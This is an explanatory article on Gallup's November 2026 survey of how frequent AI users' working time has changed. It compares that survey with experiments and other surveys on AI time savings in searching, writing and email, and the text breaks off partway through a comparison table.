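# Gallup's November 2026 survey on how frequent AI users spend their time at work

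## What did Gallup ask, and what did frequent AI users answer?

Gallup, an American polling company, surveys US employees every quarter about their use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Most of those who use AI at work use a chatbot. On 16 November 2026, Gallup published a report on how working time has changed for the employees who use AI most. These frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. Most of them report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

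Gallup's summary of the answers gives directions but no percentages. Gallup says that most frequent users, which means more than half, noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. It doesn't say "most" about searching and writing, so the share who reported spending less time on them could be nine in ten, or four in ten if only a handful reported spending more. "Most frequent users spend less time writing" is therefore a stronger claim than Gallup's. Spending less time writing also doesn't necessarily mean writing less, since someone who now drafts in ten minutes what used to take thirty may produce more text than before.

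The four items also differ in kind. Searching and writing are tasks with a start and an end, so a person can at least try to estimate how long they take. Collaboration is harder to define, since it could mean meetings, messages or a question across the desk. Mental effort is how hard the work feels, not how long it takes, so a worker could report less time on writing and unchanged effort without contradiction.

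All of these answers are self-reported, meaning that each respondent judged whether something had gone up, gone down or stayed the same since an earlier time. That earlier time differs between respondents, because one may have started using AI in 2023 and another last spring. Much of the evidence on how well people make such judgements comes from two other kinds of study. The first uses activity records, which are software logs of what people do, such as minutes spent in e-mail or in meetings. These records do not depend on memory, but they miss conversations in corridors and do not show how tiring a task was. The second is the randomised experiment, which gives AI access to people chosen at random and compares them with people not chosen. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to anything except the AI.

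### Frequent users and total users

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the page where the company tracks AI adoption at work, defines a total AI user as an employee who reports using AI at work a few times a year or more. A frequent AI user reports using it a few times a week or more. In August 2026, 53% of US employees were total users, 32% were frequent users and 16% used AI daily. Each group includes the next, so about three-fifths of total users were frequent users, and half of frequent users were daily users. The other 47% of employees used AI at work less than a few times a year or never.

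Frequent users make up 32% of employees, so a percentage of frequent users is a much smaller percentage of the workforce. If half of frequent users reported spending less time on some task, for example, they would be 16% of all employees, or about one in six. (The share of daily users is also 16%, but this is a coincidence.) The other 84% would be the frequent users who gave a different answer (16%) and the people who use AI less often or not at all (68%). Similarly, if more than half of frequent users reported no change in mental effort in the November survey, they would be more than 16% of employees and at most 32%.

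### How Gallup finds its respondents

Gallup draws respondents for its employee surveys from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 US adults that it began recruiting in 2004. It finds members by dialling random telephone numbers and contacting random addresses, and nobody can join without an invitation. Some pollsters instead use opt-in panels, whose members may have answered an online advertisement or come from a list of airline loyalty customers. Gallup points out that nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in an opt-in panel, a probability pollsters need for sampling and weighting.

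For the employee surveys, Gallup sends web questionnaires to a random sample of panel members aged 18 or over who work full time or part time for an organisation. Not everyone replies, so Gallup weights the answers, counting some people as more than one and others as less so that the sample resembles the country. If people without a university degree made up 60% of the population but only 40% of respondents, each of their answers would count one and a half times. Gallup matches its samples on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey.

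Weighting can correct only for traits on that list. Gallup (2022) put the panel's typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the typical response rate for a week-long survey at about 40%. At those rates, about 4% of the people Gallup tries to recruit would join and answer a given survey, and fewer once some members have dropped out. Younger members, Black and Hispanic members and members with less schooling drop out more often. Weighting can correct much of the resulting imbalance because age, race and education are on the list, but enthusiasm for computers is not. About 20,000 panel members cannot receive web surveys by email. If people who are comfortable online are more likely both to answer web surveys and to use AI, Gallup's adoption figures will be somewhat too high.

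For Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees between 4 and 19 February 2026. The margin of error was 0.9 percentage points, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*. Since 28% of employees used AI frequently at the time, a survey of that size would include about 6,600 frequent users, which is plenty for comparing one set of answers with another.

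### From 11% to 32% in three years

Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that 21% of employees used AI at work in 2023, when Gallup first measured it, and 11% were frequent users. The later figures below come from Gallup's tracking page and quarterly reports, including Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). The figures for the end of 2025 come from an account in The HR Digest (2026).

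| Survey | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| First quarter 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Third quarter 2026 (August) | 53% | 32% | 16% |

A one-point rise from one quarter to the next is too small to rely on, but total use has clearly risen over the whole period. The Common Sense placed the sharpest acceleration between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, when total use rose by 13 points. It rose by another 12 points over the following four quarters, so the pace has barely slowed.

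The share of employees who use AI only occasionally (total users minus frequent users) rose from 10% in 2023 to 21% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed between 20% and 22% since. Nearly all the net growth in AI use over the past year or so has therefore been in frequent use. Presumably, new people try AI at about the same rate as occasional users become frequent ones.

Only 21% of employees used AI at all in 2023, while 32% were frequent users in August 2026. Even if every 2023 user had become a frequent user, at least a third of frequent users must have started after the 2023 survey (leaving aside people who have entered or left the workforce). In the November survey, "since using AI at work" therefore covers more than three years for some respondents and perhaps a few months for others, and the tools changed a great deal over that time.

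The *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), by the polling firm Ipsos, found nearly the same share of frequent users as Gallup. Ipsos asked 1,309 employed people in mid-June 2026 how much they used AI tools at work. Eight per cent answered several times a day, 9% daily and 12% a few times a week, a total of 29%, against 30% in Gallup's second-quarter round a few weeks earlier. The surveys differ much more on how many people use AI at all, which was 62% for Ipsos and 52% for Gallup. The Ipsos total includes the 10% who chose "a few times a month" and the 23% who chose "rarely". The gap is probably due to the list of answers, since a person who has tried a chatbot once or twice can honestly tick "rarely" but may not think of that as a few times a year. The estimate of frequent users looks much more reliable than the estimate of total users, which is some reassurance about the group in the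 November report.

### Which jobs frequent users hold

AI use varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the seven other industries Gallup tracks. A year earlier, Kemp reported a similar order for total use, with 76% of employees in technology using AI at least a few times a year, compared with 38% in manufacturing, 37% in healthcare and 33% in retail. Education is nearer the top than the bottom. In the survey from the end of 2025, majorities of employees in schools and in universities used AI at least a few times a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

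Frequent AI use is also more common among senior employees. In 2023, 17% of leaders, 15% of managers and 9% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) were frequent users. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 51%, 36% and 26%, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. The gap between leaders and individual contributors grew from 8 percentage points to 25. In mid-2025, 19% of all employees were frequent users, compared with 27% of white-collar workers and 33% of people who manage other managers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Artificial Intelligence Use Has Doubled in Two Years* (2025).

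Based on the survey's rates, individual contributors make up roughly half to three-quarters of all frequent users. Overall frequent use was 30% in the second quarter of 2026, and rates of 51%, 36% and 26% can average out to 30% only if individual contributors are between 60% and 84% of employees. Leaders are heavily over-represented among frequent users but are still a minority of them.

Employers and managers may also influence how often employees use AI. In August 2026, 49% of employees reported that their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 26% that it had communicated a clear plan for integrating them. Within organisations that have adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the team's use of AI are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Gallup recommends that companies equip their managers to support AI. The figures are consistent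 with that advice, but they would look much the same if managers supported AI mainly in teams whose work already suited it.

### What they use AI for

The two activities that frequent users report spending less time on, searching and writing, are also the most common uses of AI at work. Kemp found that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general assistance or problem-solving. Far fewer used it for data science or analytics (18%), making presentations (17%), coding (16%) or automating processes (16%). A year earlier, Gallup had described the purposes differently and got compatible results, with 42% of users consolidating information, 41% generating ideas and 36% learning new things.

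People report saving time on tasks they commonly use AI for, which supports the November finding. Large reported savings on a task they hardly ever use AI for would have suggested that they were expressing a general liking for the technology. However, some frequent users who report no change in their writing time have probably never asked an AI to write anything. About half of all AI users don't use it for writing, and about half don't use it for search. Those shares will be lower among frequent users, who are more likely than occasional users to use AI for every purpose Gallup listed.

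Frequent users are also more likely than infrequent users to use AI for specialised tasks. Twenty-two per cent use it for help with coding, compared with 8% of infrequent users. They are also more likely to use it for automation (21% against 8%) and for managing tasks, schedules or projects (21% against 9%). A programmer who has handed part of the coding to AI has seen a real change in the working day, which "searching" and "writing" don't describe very well.

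A respondent who ticked "writing" may use AI much as Joyce Hatzidakis does, a high-school art teacher in Riverside, California, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. She uses a chatbot to tidy up messages to parents. She scribbles a note without worrying about how it sounds, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, reads the result and has it edited again if it is not quite right. The benefit she mentions is that fewer parents complain. The chatbot saves her time only if the scribbling, rereading and re-editing take less time than writing one careful message by hand, and a respondent like her would have to work that out while answering the survey.

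### AI users already tend to hold better jobs

Six weeks before the November report, Jones wrote in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026) that employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity but are also more likely than others to hold a good job already. The finding comes from Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a survey of more than 17,000 workers run with the non-profit Jobs for the Future and The Families and Workers Fund. The partners collected the data in early 2026, according to Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026). They score each job on pay and financial security, safety and respect at work, chances to develop, a say in decisions, and control over schedule and workload. By that standard, 41% of US workers have what the study calls a quality job. The share is 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32%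 among those who never use it.

*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, in the same study, 28% of employees use AI at least weekly and 54% have not used it at work. Gallup's figure for frequent use in the first quarter of 2026 was also 28%, although "at least weekly" is a slightly looser test than "a few times a week".

It seems unlikely that AI caused most of the 20-point gap in job quality between users and non-users. Most employers had pay scales, benefits and predictable hours long before anyone there used a chatbot, and the industries at the top of Gallup's adoption list, such as technology and finance, also paid well in 2020. But the gap alone does not show whether the better jobs or the AI use came first, and AI could in principle have improved some of these jobs.

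Such a difference can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people studied differ from others before AI has any effect on them. The job-quality study, for example, scores how much control people have over when and how they work, among other things. Someone with that control can rearrange the day around a faster way of drafting, while a cashier with a fixed shift mostly cannot. People who do similar work also differ. Using their own national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that in most occupations fewer than half of workers have adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They conclude that who adopts the technology may matter as much as which tasks it helps with.

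The November question partly guards against this because it asks frequent users to compare themselves with their own past, not with their colleagues. A programmer who was always quick at finding things would not report a change merely for being quick. But the way people become frequent users weakens that protection. In the first-quarter report, Kemp noted that frequent users describe larger productivity gains and suggested that employees who find a clear use for AI keep using it. The second-quarter report linked using AI for more purposes with reporting more benefit, and Kemp cautioned that people who see value in AI may simply look for more uses.

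Suppose a hundred employees try AI for their writing. It saves time for forty of them, who go on to use it several times a week. The other sixty get little out of it and end up using it once a month. If a pollster surveys only the frequent users, all forty will truthfully report spending less time on writing. Among everyone who tried AI, only 40% would report this, and the share might be lower still among employees who haven't tried it yet.

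## Does AI cut the time people spend searching and writing?

Studies that measure time support part of what frequent users told Gallup. In a randomised experiment at 66 large firms, office workers who got an AI assistant spent less time on email but no less time in their word processor. There is less evidence on searching, and it is more mixed. In an experiment with students, those who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Both experiments' results include people who rarely used the AI as well as people who used it often.

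### How a chatbot shortens a search or a draft

Suppose an employee needs to know how much notice a supplier must give before raising its prices. With an ordinary search, the employee types some keywords, scans the results, opens a document and skims it for the right clause. If the clause isn't there, the employee tries other keywords, and a hard question can take many rounds. With a chatbot that can search the company's files, the employee asks the question in a full sentence. The software then runs the searches and writes one answer from what it retrieves, so the employee skips most of the opening and skimming.

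Web searches show signs of the same change. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) reported a Pew Research Center analysis of Google use in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not, as one would expect if the summary replaces some page visits. But fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less time spent searching, and the two groups of searches may differ in other ways. Someone who asks a simple factual question may get a summary and have little reason to click anyway, while someone looking for a shop's website has to click.

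When writing, people save time by editing a draft instead of composing one. A person starting from a blank page has to decide what to say, put it in order and word every sentence. A chatbot can do most of the wording and much of the ordering in seconds. Reading is also much faster than typing. College students read silently at about 250 words a minute, so a 500-word draft takes about two minutes to read. Typing the same text at 40 words a minute would take more than twelve minutes, even without pausing to think.

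### What prompting, reading and checking add

Using a chatbot also adds work for the employee, such as explaining the task and reading, checking and correcting the draft. Say a memo normally takes 30 minutes. If writing the prompt takes 5 minutes, reading the draft takes 2, and checking and editing it take 8, the memo takes 15. If the draft is full of figures that the employee has to look up, checking and editing might take 25 minutes, and the memo takes 32. For a two-line message, writing the prompt can take as long as writing the message.

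*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) presents a simple model of work in which AI makes a worker more efficient at a task but adds "process frictions", namely prompting, verification and coordination. When these frictions outweigh the gain in efficiency, the task takes longer than before.

Checking AI output can take a lot of time. Mozannar and colleagues (2024) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent about a third of their coding time double-checking and editing its suggestions. All activities related to the assistant took up more than half of their coding time. A colleague who receives AI-assisted text may also have to do some of the checking, and the writer's own estimate of time saved would leave that out.

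Cutting these steps short saves time but can make the work worse. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 knowledge workers wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. Their briefs were better than the others', even the second time, when everyone used a plain interface. An employee who skips the planning may therefore report saving more time but hand in a worse brief.

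### Faster writing in the laboratory

Early experiments on AI and writing timed people on single tasks. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that access to ChatGPT helped professionals finish writing tasks faster and produce better writing. The participants also enjoyed the work more.

In laboratory experiments like this, researchers typically choose a task that suits the AI and ask participants to do nothing else. Employees have to work out which parts of their job suit the tool and change some habits, all between meetings and interruptions. Noy and Zhang's result is good evidence that AI can speed up a suitable piece of writing, but it doesn't show how much less time people spend writing in an ordinary week, which is closer to what Gallup asked.

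### The Copilot experiment at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied people's ordinary working weeks. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word (documents). The rest kept their existing tools. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the random assignment for six months. Nobody had to use Copilot for any particular task.

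Copilot could summarise an email chain, flag messages that needed a reply, draft an answer, and answer questions about a worker's inbox. In Teams it summarised meetings, and in Word it drafted text and answered questions about a document.

The researchers used the programs' activity records, starting several months before the experiment. They compared changes in each licensed worker's habits with changes among workers at the same firm who had not received a licence.

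| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of getting a licence | Estimated effect of regular use | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours | Yes |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | −0.83 hours | Yes |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 hours | +1.44 hours | +3.96 hours | Yes |
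| Time in Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | +0.08 hours | +0.19 hours | No |
| Time in Word | 1.63 hours | +0.11 hours | +0.24 hours | No |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 | No |

Getting a Copilot licence cut email time by 11% on average. The estimated cut for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, was 31%. This second figure adjusts for the many licence holders who rarely used the tool. Per 100 licences, workers saved about 129 hours a week in total, and the licences turned about 36 people into regular users. Dividing 129 by 36 gives roughly 3.6 hours a week each. This calculation credits the whole saving to regular users, so their true figure is lower if occasional users also saved time.

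The way the software measured email time may also exaggerate the saving. A session began when a worker opened an email and continued as long as they opened another within 15 minutes. Someone who glanced at messages at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20, and did other work in between, would seem to have spent at least 20 minutes on email. If they read all three in a row, the session could be far shorter. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the 3.6 hours may be time that workers had never spent on email, although fewer interruptions are still a benefit.

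#### Was the email saving a saving in writing?

Before the experiment, workers replied to about 14 email threads a week, or roughly one for every 50 minutes of recorded email time. Typing a reply rarely takes that long, so most of the time was probably spent reading, looking for things and pausing between messages. Regular Copilot users replied to about as many threads as before, and about as quickly, but spent less recorded time on email. Much of the saving may have come from summaries and from asking Copilot where something was. If so, the email result supports Gallup's finding on searching more than its finding on writing.

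The most direct measure of writing is time in Word, and it did not fall. The estimate is imprecise because only 2,525 of the workers used Word regularly. Its margin of error runs from about 10 minutes less a week to about 40 minutes more, for people who had been spending a little over an hour and a half a week in Word. A large cut is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Word's Copilot was also the least used of the three Copilots studied, and people do plenty of writing outside Word.

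Workers finished documents somewhat sooner on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement was clear only for documents that several people worked on. These had taken an average of 12 days from creation to completion, and with regular Copilot use they took about three days (25%) less. Documents with a single author were no faster. This is odd if AI mainly helps by speeding up drafting, because a single author has the most drafting to do. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have been more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to write text for them. Finishing three days sooner also doesn't mean three days less work, because much of the time before a shared document is finished, nobody is working on it.

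#### Why meetings did not change

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but they spent as long in meetings as before. The researchers' main explanation is that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, but they need colleagues to agree to shorter or fewer meetings. The typical worker in the study had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar for workers with more such colleagues, but on average only 37% of that group's close colleagues had access.

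#### How far the results apply to Gallup's frequent users

The experiment probably understates how much AI does for frequent users in 2026. It counted workers as regular Copilot users even if they opened it only once a week in half the weeks, whereas Gallup's frequent users use AI a few times every week. The tools have also improved a lot since 2024. And workers without Copilot could still use ChatGPT, so the experiment measured only what Copilot added to the tools people already had.

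The results may also overstate the technology's benefits. Microsoft sells Copilot, its marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers work for the company. The firms had volunteered to be early adopters, yet the average licence holder used Copilot in only 6% of weeks at one firm, compared with 75% at another. Still, the random assignment and automatic records make the email result hard to dismiss. The study also found no change in Word or in meetings, which a company hoping to advertise its product would be unlikely to want.

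### Which tasks get shorter, according to Korean workers

Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, covering a wider range of tasks than activity records can. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list suited to their occupation and reported how AI had changed the time they spent on each, for example 30 minutes less a day on five days a week. This is more specific than Gallup's question, but the answers are still self-reported, and there is no comparison group.

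Among respondents who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average. About half reported little or no change, and a few reported saving more than 20%. Newer workers saved more than experienced ones.

The economists then looked at the 156 tasks that at least 30 respondents had chosen. Respondents reported time savings on 140 of these tasks and increases on 10, with an average saving of 1.9%. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis, while developing educational materials had a saving of 9.8%. Suh and Oh also list coding and document drafting among the activities with the largest reductions, which agrees with what Gallup's respondents report about writing.

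Suh and Oh define time saved as a share of a worker's actual working hours, so a 1.9% saving would be about 45 minutes in a 40-hour week. It probably doesn't mean that people did the task 1.9% faster. On the same reading, 11.8% would be nearly five hours. For the typical user, about 70% of the total saving came from a single task. A Gallup respondent could easily have a similar week, spending much less time on writing and about the same on everything else.

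The tasks that took longer mainly involved physical coordination or handling customers' complaints. Suh and Oh suggest that AI can get in the way when a task depends on human judgement or on being there in person. For instance, an employee who wants help with an angry customer has to explain the history of the dispute to the chatbot before it can suggest a reply. But some of these tasks may have had only about 30 respondents, and with 156 tasks compared, a few could show an increase by chance.

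### Why searching can rise when writing falls

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI had opposite effects on the time students spent reading and searching and the time they spent writing. In spring 2025, they gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students got a ChatGPT account, and about 70% used it. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website, but no AI.

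Students without AI reported spending 53.4% of their time on writing, including editing and taking notes, and 44.5% on reading and searching. With AI, the share for writing was 5.3 percentage points lower and the share for reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. In a session of about 33 minutes, that is a little under two minutes less writing and about a minute and a half more reading and searching. The evidence for the decrease in writing is fairly strong, but the increase in reading and searching is of borderline statistical significance. Editing was the only writing activity that took more time with AI, probably because some students were revising the AI's text instead of writing their own.

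The time limit explains part of this. Most students used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI, so any time they saved on writing had to go to other activities. Employees often have no such limit on a single task. Suppose someone used to spend 15 minutes searching and 20 minutes writing to produce a short report, and with AI spends 12 minutes searching and 8 minutes writing. Searching's share of the total time rises from 43% to 60%, but it takes three minutes less. The students' result is therefore compatible with Gallup's, in which frequent users say both activities take less time.

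Contractor and Reyes also offer a model in which a student can use AI as a tutor or have it write the essay. Tutoring makes an hour of reading and searching more productive because the student can ask for explanations and follow up on them, which gives the student a reason to do more of it. If AI writes the essay, the student has less reason to read and search or to write, but cuts back on writing the most. Both uses make reading and searching a larger share of the total time.

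Of the students with access to AI, 56% asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. Those who used it only to do the work for them spent 32% less time on reading and searching than those who used it only for help, and 15% less time overall. The students chose how to use the AI, and the study's percentages imply that only about seven used it solely to do the work. Still, the difference is in the direction the model predicts.

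Something similar could happen at work, where quicker searches may lead people to search more often. Dillon and colleagues say of work in general that people may do more of a task when it takes less time. An employee who looks up five things a week at ten minutes each spends 50 minutes searching. If each search takes four minutes with AI, the same five searches take 20 minutes. But the employee may also start looking up things that weren't worth ten minutes, and fifteen searches a week would take an hour.

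AI can also give people more to read. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the Copilot experiment, found that workers with access opened colleagues' documents more often. A summary may make it easier to look into a document that a worker would otherwise have ignored.

How much searching people report also depends on what they count as searching. An employee might have spent an hour a week on Google before, and now spend 40 minutes a week asking a chatbot questions and reading its answers. That employee spends 20 minutes less on searching if chatbot questions count, and an hour less if they don't. Either way, the employee could truthfully tell Gallup that searching now takes less time.

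## How many hours does AI save?

US workers who use AI at work estimate that it saves them roughly two hours a week on average. The average across all workers, including those who never use it, is around an hour. Most users save less than the average because a small minority report saving a full day a week or more. These figures come from surveys other than Gallup's because Kemp's summary gives only the direction of the change.

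"Time saved" means the extra time the same work would have taken without AI. Workers have to guess this number, because they didn't also do that week's work without AI.

### About two hours a week per user

The GenAI Adoption Tracker, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, publishes quarterly estimates of the time AI saves. Each estimate comes from a survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. The respondents belong to an online panel and receive a small payment, whereas Gallup uses a random sample. The researchers set quotas for traits such as age, education and income, and weight the answers. Their results on hours worked, earnings and working from home closely match those of government surveys, which is reassuring because the quotas covered none of these.

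According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. The possible answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and everyone else is counted as saving no time.

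In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. AI use took up 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. A slightly smaller group, 39.2%, had used it in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If everyone works 40 hours a week, whether or not they use AI, these percentages translate as follows:

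- **Per worker:** 2.2% of 40 hours is about 53 minutes.
- **Per user:** 53 minutes divided by 0.452 is about 117 minutes, or nearly two hours.
- **Per user in the previous week:** 53 minutes divided by 0.392 is about two and a quarter hours.
- **Per hour of AI use:** 6.3% of 40 hours is about 151 minutes of use per worker. Saving 53 minutes in 151 is the same as saving 21 minutes in every hour.

An hour of work with AI therefore accomplishes what would take about 81 minutes without it. The last figure is the roughest, because respondents report their daily AI use in wide brackets, such as one to four hours. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals those answers allow.

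The share of all workers' hours saved by AI has grown from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.2%, mostly because more people use it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming that users saved 5.4% of their hours. The May 2026 figures imply almost the same saving, 5.6%, for people who had used AI in the previous week. But the survey can't measure growth among the heaviest savers, because someone whose saving rose from five hours to ten would tick "more than four" both times.

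The US Census Bureau asked a nearly identical question in March 2026 and got similar answers. According to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. Recent users were therefore about 38% of all workers, compared with 39% in the tracker two months later. The bureau asked these recent users how many more hours they would have needed without AI.

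| Answer | Share of people who used AI in the previous week |
|---|---|
| AI use required additional time | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour saved | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The median user saved one to two hours, and about one in eight saved nothing or lost time. The average is about 1.9 hours if people in the top group saved five hours each, and about 2.3 if they saved eight. These estimates use the midpoint of each of the other brackets and assume that people who lost time lost an hour. The tracker's figure of two and a quarter hours falls within that range.

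### A few workers save most of the hours

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how unequal the savings are. The Northeastern University team surveyed 38,375 US adults online between June and August 2026, including 20,275 workers. The team counted as AI users the 45% of workers who used AI for work at least once a month.

Thirty-three per cent of all workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Nine per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

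In a group of 100 workers with these proportions, 55 don't use AI regularly, 12 use it but save less than an hour a week, 24 save between one and eight hours, and nine save at least eight. If the 24 save three hours each and the nine save ten each, the group saves 162 hours a week, and the nine account for 90 of those hours. The average is 1.6 hours per worker, although 67 of the 100 workers save less than one hour.

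The savings are more unequal in money than in hours. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by the worker's household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68% of the total value. Household income is a crude measure of the value of a worker's hour, since it can include a partner's pay. But workers in richer households are also more likely to save time. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54% of workers save at least an hour a week, compared with 19% in households earning under $50,000.

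### Education, industry and training

Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of workers whose education ended with high school. Most of this gap exists because workers with graduate degrees are more likely to use AI. In the Northeastern survey, 74% of them use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high-school graduates. Among users, about 80% of those with graduate degrees and 67% of high-school graduates save at least an hour. If high-school graduates who use AI were as likely to save an hour as users with graduate degrees, the share of all high-school graduates saving an hour would rise only from 20% to 24%.

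Men are more likely than women to save at least an hour (38% compared with 27%). Workers aged 25 to 44 are more likely to do so (39%) than workers aged 45 to 64 (28%) or 18 to 24 (25%).

The differences between industries are as large as those in education:

| Industry | Workers who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
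| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |

The tracker also shows above-average savings in office jobs. In business and financial occupations, AI saved 3.2% of all work hours in early 2026, up from 1.5% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

Time savings vary even among jobs that suit AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can help, including software development, law, journalism and teaching. Marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved 6.8% of their working hours, or 2.7 hours in a 40-hour week. Teachers whose schools did not encourage it saved 0.6%, or 14 minutes. Encouraged workers used chatbots more often and reported saving more time on each day they used them.

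The evidence on training is less clear. About a third of AI users in the Northeastern survey had received formal training from their employer. Of these, 83% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without training. Training may have helped, but employers may also have trained the people whose work already suited AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that training without encouragement was associated with smaller reported benefits in Denmark. It suggests that some courses aim to prevent misuse, not to make people faster. A course on client confidentiality, for example, may lead lawyers to use chatbots less.

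#### What employers expect

Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who say almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also say their employer has expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who say only a few people use it. Widespread AI use may raise employers' expectations, but demanding employers may also be more likely to push their staff to use AI.

Not all workers who save time with AI believe it is making their occupation more productive. About 73% of AI users in the survey save at least an hour a week, but only 51% think AI is already raising productivity in their line of work. Among other workers, the share is 10%.

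### Do the savings appear in pay and hours records?

So far, the time chatbots save hasn't shown up in Danish workers' pay or recorded hours. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to link survey answers to monthly records of each person's pay and working hours. They then compared people who had used chatbots for work with similar people in the same occupations who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

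Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers didn't, and other users earned about 4% more. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT, so a study of 2024 alone could easily have credited them to AI. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, users' pay and recorded hours changed by about as much as non-users' did, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or who reported saving more than an hour a day.

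The average user in the Danish survey reported saving 2.8% of working hours, or 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. If users had worked that much less, their recorded hours should have shown it. But a worker who finishes a report an hour early usually stays at work and starts on something else, so the recorded hours stay the same. The records are therefore consistent both with real savings that people spent on other work and with people overestimating their savings.

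In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains turned into higher earnings. With a 2.8% productivity gain, someone earning the equivalent of $50,000 a year would receive roughly $40 to $100 more annually.

### Why the surveys disagree

The table below converts percentages into time using a 40-hour week. It includes the Korean survey by Suh and Oh.

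| Survey | Who counts as a user | Saving per user per week | Saving per worker, including non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Adoption Tracker, May 2026 | Used AI for work in the previous week (39%) | 2 hours 15 minutes | 53 minutes |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Used AI for work in the previous week (38%) | About 1.9 to 2.3 hours | About 43 to 53 minutes |
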